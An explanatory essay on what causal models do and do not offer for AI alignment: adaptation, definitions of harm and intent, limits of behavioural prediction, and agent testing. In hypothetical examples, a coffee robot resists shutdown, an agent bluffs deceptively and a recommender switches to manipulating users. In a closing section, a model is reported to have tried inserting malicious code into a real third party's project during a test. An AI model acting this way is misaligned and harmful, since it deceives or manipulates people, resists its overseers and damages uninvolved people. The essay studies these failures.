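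Suppose X causes Y and each can take K values. The causal model stores the probability of each value of X and the probabilities of Y given X. The reversed model stores the probability of each value of Y and the probabilities of X given Y. If something changes how common each value of X is, the causal model has to update only K numbers, while the reversed model has to update K² + K. With K = 20, that is 20 numbers against 420. Le Priol and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the old and new numbers, on a logarithmic scale, is at least K times as large for the reversed model. This distance largely determines how quickly a standard learning method adapts, and in simulations the causal model adapted faster.

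The conjecture fails when the change affects Y. The analysis considers the case where Y stops depending on X, as when a thermometer breaks and its readings no longer follow the temperature. The causal model then has to relearn the readings separately for each of the 20 temperatures, and either model can start closer to its new values. The reversed model was consistently faster in one set of simulations, while neither model was consistently faster in another. With an even mix of changes to causes and effects, the causal model was still faster on average in the first set.

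These learners adjusted all their numbers a little after each example, without identifying what had changed. An agent that had identified the broken thermometer could replace the whole table in one step. The advantage of a causal model may therefore depend on identifying the change, which Ceriscioli and Mohan's planner tries to do.

### Whether general learning at scale would be enough

A common objection to building explicit causal models into agents is that large models trained on enough data will learn whatever causal structure they need. According to Madapathi, an ordinary predictive model should be able to learn the effects of an agent's actions if the agent sees the full state, nothing hidden influences both its actions and their results, and there is enough data on the relevant actions and states. The models without a graph in Ghosh and colleagues' study learned these effects. The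 strongest agents in the repair tests described earlier were also general language models.

More data of the same kind did not close the gap between unstructured and causal models on new combinations of actions, at least in small networks. On three of Madapathi's 10-variable worlds, twenty times as much training data lowered the best unstructured model's score for setting two variables from 0.48 to 0.27 (lower is better). The causal model's score fell from 0.29 to 0.10, so its lead was almost as large as before. In Song and Cai's simulation, more records also can't remove the error from hidden confounding.

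A general learner that tries out varied actions for itself, including combinations, might solve both problems. The studies support training on that kind of data more strongly than building in a causal graph. Neither Madapathi nor Ghosh and colleagues tested large models, so a frontier model may combine actions better than these small networks did. An explicit graph looks most useful where experiments are scarce, part of the situation is hidden and the variables are already known, as they often are in a database or a factory. When an agent has to find the variables in raw pixels, engineers risk giving it a wrong graph, which was worse in these experiments than no graph.

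## What causal understanding would and would not do for alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. Causal knowledge helps much more with failures caused by mistakes about causes than with those caused by bad goals. The driving network that waited for the brake light, for example, had no objectionable goal but braked for the wrong reason. An agent can also understand its surroundings well and use that understanding to pursue something nobody wanted.

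### Fewer mistakes when conditions change

Developers can test an agent in only some of the conditions it will meet. An agent that relies on a correlation may pass every test and fail as soon as the correlation breaks, whereas an agent that tracks mechanisms can work out which of its expectations still hold. The theorems on robustness support this argument, but they define success by the payoff the agent maximises, which may not be the one people care about.

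### Checking a plan against a model

If people could read an agent's world model, they could predict a plan's effects before the agent carried it out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests writing a definition of harm into a safety specification (a formal statement of what a system must not do) and verifying it against a world model.

Suppose the hospital's specification requires at least 65% of patients to recover. A causal model predicts that 60% will recover if nobody gets the drug and 70% if everyone does, so the check rejects withholding the drug and approves giving it to everyone. A model that treats the correlation as the drug's effect predicts 72% if nobody gets the drug and 58% if everyone does, so the same check wrongly approves withholding it.

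The result of the check therefore depends on whose model it uses. The agent's own model could reveal plans that the agent expects to cause harm, but it would contain all of the agent's mistakes. A separately built model might reveal those mistakes, but it could lack much of what a capable agent knows.

Extracting the agent's model is also difficult because it requires knowing the agent's goal. Richens and Everitt point out that their proofs provide a way to elicit a causal model from a robust agent, but the method takes that goal as an input. In the guessing game, an agent that earned 1 for any correct guess switched its answer at q = 0.625, which implied that p = 0.8. If the agent instead cares twice as much about being right when it guesses 1, it will switch where 2 × q × p = 1 − q × p, so the same switching point means that p is only 0.53. An observer who trusts the official reward will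 still infer 0.8. This limits the method's use for alignment, where the agent's real goal is often in doubt.

Researchers who look for a model inside the network, as in the Othello studies, don't have to assume a goal, but they must find the representation and show that the agent uses it.

### A causal definition of harm

A specification that forbids harm needs a definition of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are equal, but doctors would choose treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived.

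Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing how well off someone is with how well off the same person would have been under a default action, which here is no treatment. If U is the person's utility, the expected harm of an action is the average of

max{0, U(default) − U(action)}.

The maximum ensures that one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. The expected benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

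Let U be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. If whether treatment 2 kills a patient is independent of whether they would have recovered untreated, half of the patients it kills would have survived without it. Since it kills 20% of patients, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

| | Survive | Survive only because of the treatment | Die only because of the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
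| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in average utility, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises average utility is therefore indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues propose that it maximise U − λh instead, where h is the harm and λ is the extra weight given to it. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which could cause Alice huge losses.

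An assistant that penalises variance to prevent this will never choose the trade. Whatever multiple of the variance it subtracts from the expected return, it does better by rescaling the investment if the penalty is small, or by cancelling it if the penalty is large. The trade can't leave Alice worse off than if the assistant had left her investment alone, and an assistant that measures harm against that default will choose the trade once λ is about 12 or more.

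### What the definition requires

The 10% figure for treatment 2 depends on the assumption about which patients it kills. If it killed only patients who would have died anyway, its harm would be zero, and if it killed only patients who would have lived, its harm would be 20%. A trial could not settle this, because it would measure only the survival rates of 50% and 80%.

The hospital's drug has the same problem, since the recovery rates for severe cases fit both an SCM in which the drug harmed nobody and one in which it harmed 40% of those patients. Counterfactual harm therefore belongs to the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, and a causal Bayesian network generally isn't enough to determine it.

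This weakens one reason for extracting an agent's causal model. Richens and Everitt argue that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a causal model that can support formal definitions of harm and intent. But their theorems show only that a causal Bayesian network can be recovered, so even a perfectly extracted model would often give only a range for the amount of harm.

Bellot and colleagues try to calculate the range of harm that an AI might believe its decision causes, given how it behaves. Their printed formula can't be right. For treatment 1 it gives a minimum harm of 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3, although that treatment harms nobody. The expression actually limits how many patients would survive with or without treatment. If r is the survival rate under the action and r₀ the rate under the default, the standard limits are

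max{0, r₀ − r} ≤ harm ≤ min{r₀, 1 − r}.

This gives a range from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. So they are right about the broader point that behaviour limits an AI's beliefs about harm, but the limits can be too wide to distinguish a harmless treatment from a dangerous one.

### Harm compared with what?

The definition also depends on the default. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show how this dependence can cause problems with more than two options. They imagine three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

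| | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (rank 1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment whenever it is at least as likely to help a patient as to harm one. Strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than they would be with no treatment, so doctors adopt them. Weak antibiotics leave the same share of patients better off than they would be with strong ones, so doctors switch again. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients are now worse off than they would have been with no treatment.

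Sawant and Stensrud favour comparing average utilities, which an ordinary trial can measure and which can't produce such a circle. If utility equals rank, all three options average 3.5. But averages also can't distinguish treatments 1 and 2, the case that motivated the counterfactual definition.

Their objection is strongest against a rule that counts patients, ignores how much each one gains or loses, and updates the default after every switch. With a fixed default, the score U − λh gives each option a single number, so its ranking of the options can't cycle. But because the three options have equal averages, any penalty for harm then makes an agent stay with whichever one people happened to call the default.

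*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a rival definition of harm, which compares the actual outcome with a default level of utility and builds on a formal account of when one event causes another. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also describes a definition with a default utility, and notes that the default depends on the context. People would have to agree on that default before anyone could verify a plan.

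### Intent and deception

Causal models can also separate what an agent intends from what it merely causes. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to collect the insurance. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will.

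The definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot that fetches coffee may resist attempts to switch it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. If someone guaranteed that it would stay on, it would have no need to resist, so by this definition it resists shutdown intentionally, even if survival is not one of its goals in itself.

Deception depends on intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a game in which a defender is usually strong but sometimes weak, and an attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. The defender does best by always standing its ground, so that it looks strong. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would honestly retreat when weak. The defender therefore intends its bluff to prevent an attack, and when it is weak, the bluff works by misleading the attacker.

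These tests depend on what an agent would do if the world were different. Ward and colleagues give two definitions of intention, one based on an agent's own model and one based on its behaviour, and prove that they agree if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. To apply the behavioural definition, an observer has to see the agent in the altered situations or predict what it would do there.

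### What behaviour in one setting leaves open

Bellot and colleagues prove that it is often impossible to predict from an AI's past behaviour what it will do after its setting changes. This holds even if the observer knows the AI's goal, the AI correctly predicts the outcome of every decision in its current setting (they call this being grounded), and it always takes the decision that is best according to its internal model. Several internal models can fit everything the AI has done but lead to different choices after a change.

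In the medical example, two of the five patient types naturally have Z = 1, and a second drug will now set Z to 1 for everyone. The observer wants to know the AI's *preference gap*, the average outcome it expects from treatment 1 minus the average it expects from treatment 0.

The second drug changes nothing for the two types who already had Z = 1. Treatment 1 works for both of them and treatment 0 for only one, which contributes 0.2 to the gap. Nobody has seen the other three types with Z = 1. The AI may believe that treatment 1 would work for all three and treatment 0 for none, or the reverse, so these patients contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The gap therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

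In symbols, with a subscript for the treatment, the lower limit is

P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4.

In this example, the gap is 0.6 in the true model and −0.4 in the rival model, which is exactly at the limit. Since the range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The theorem covers any number of decisions and gives an exact condition for ruling one out. When the decision doesn't affect Z, as here, and Z = 1 already occurred in a share p of cases, the remaining cases can shift the gap by up to 1 − p in either direction. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the familiar cases contribute more than 1 − p to the gap, which requires p to be more than one half. For example, if four of the five types naturally had Z = 1, and treatment 1 worked for all four of them and treatment 0 for only one, the gap would lie between 0.4 and 0.8,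 so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction even harder. The first four rows of the table cover the second drug, and the last two cover other changes.

| What the observer can assume | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|
| The AI predicts outcomes perfectly and has the stated goal | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| The AI's predicted probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
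| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which is at least 90% likely to be good when the stated measure is | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| The AI pursues its own measure, with no known link to the stated one | −1 | 1 |
| The new patients are older, and 90% have Z = 1 for unknown reasons | −0.56 | 1 |
| Something that affects Z has changed, and nobody knows how | −1 | 1 |

If the range is −1 to 1, past behaviour provides no information about the choice. A similar limit applies to inferring the AI's beliefs about fairness. Bellot and colleagues ask how much better or worse the AI thinks a person would have fared as a member of another group, such as another gender. If the average outcome is 0.7, the believed difference could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. An observer could never conclude from behaviour in one setting that an AI intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to fair.

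These ranges cover what is possible, however unlikely. A real training method may favour some internal models, such as simpler ones, but Bellot and colleagues don't assume any such preference. Knowing that no hidden factor connects certain variables also narrows the ranges, as does observing the agent in more settings. The theorem is therefore a reason to test an agent under the changes it will face and study its internals, instead of relying on a good record.

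### Testing an agent by changing its surroundings

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) developed a method for such tests in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. An analyst puts a trained agent in a simulator and looks for possible explanations of its behaviour. The analyst then expresses these as a causal model, estimates the model's probabilities from simulated runs, and computes what should happen after an intervention. The analyst can also rewind a run and change one thing to compare two versions of the same situation.

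One of their six test cases is a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor matched the side the pill was on. Agent B also trained in mazes where they did not match. Both find the pill almost every time in the matching mazes, so watching them there can't show whether each one follows the pill or the floor.

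| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes left when the analyst puts the pill on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes to the side that matches the floor when the analyst sets the floor | about 99% | about 50% |

The second row uses the formula that gave the hospital drug's true effect, with the floor in place of severity. Agent A goes in opposite directions on grass and sand, so averaged over both floors, it reaches a pill on the left only about half the time.

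An experiment like this can distinguish only between explanations the analyst has thought of. Déletang and colleagues note that moving the pill reveals that something is wrong with agent A, but finding out what the agent follows instead can be much harder. Their mazes were also tiny, and their agents could not recognise a test. The method would fail on an agent that behaved differently in tests, unless the analyst could make a test look like ordinary use.

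### One model can serve many goals

The experiment doesn't show whether agent A has a false belief or an unwanted goal. It might be looking for the pill and expect the floor to indicate where the pill is. It might equally have learned to go to the side that matches the floor, whether or not there is a pill there.

The best-known early example of a wrongly learned goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In 2021 Lauro Langosco and others trained agents to run and jump past obstacles to a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

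A better model of the game would not have solved this. An agent could know exactly how jumping works and what happens when it touches a coin, and still aim for the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin. Both goals earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either one. Levels with the coin in other places would distinguish the two goals, but only if the designers thought to include such levels.

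Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system with a correct causal model. It earns 1 if a user watches what it recommends and 0 otherwise. Users prefer either comedy or drama, and they watch anything that matches their preference or is addictive. The system can infer each user's preference perfectly, so matching the preference and showing addictive content both earn 1 every time. Knowing what makes people watch therefore doesn't determine whether the system will help or manipulate them.

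With a small change to the example, knowing the effect of addictive content makes the system's behavior worse. If the system could infer preferences correctly only 90% of the time, the helpful policy would earn 0.9 and the manipulative one would still earn 1. A system that had discovered the effect would switch to the manipulative policy, while one that hadn't would stay with the helpful one.

The hospital's records could protect patients from a malicious agent in the same way. Suppose an agent wants as few patients as possible to recover. If it trusts the correlation, it will think the drug is harmful and give it to everyone, and 70% of patients will recover. If it learns the true mechanism, it will withhold the drug, and only 60% will recover.

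Richens and Everitt's third theorem generalizes this point, because the causal model it describes works equally well for payoffs people would welcome and those they would fear. Robustness can then be dangerous, because an agent with a harmful goal will keep pursuing it effectively when people change the conditions to stop the agent.

Some good goals require causal knowledge. An agent can't minimise counterfactual harm without estimating what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson prove that standard learning algorithms that can't reason counterfactually will pursue harmful policies after certain distributional shifts. But someone still has to give the agent the aim of avoiding harm.

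### Stating that an attack is harmful and attacking anyway

An agent may also fail to act on what it appears to know. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined why in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and its technical report. In simulated replays, the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful, but evidence that the target was real did not make it attack less often.

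The replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) are good evidence about this model because the researchers made as many as 16 changes to its notes and then observed both its answers and its actions. These changes shifted the model's answers but not its actions, so a correct answer about harm is weak evidence that the same knowledge will guide what a model does.

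The replays can't show that the model was considering this knowledge while it attacked. It often reasoned, on weak evidence, that the maintainer was simulated, and in many runs it didn't consider real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the training information to test this. They also studied only cybersecurity challenges. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs, so the model didn't simply ignore its notes.
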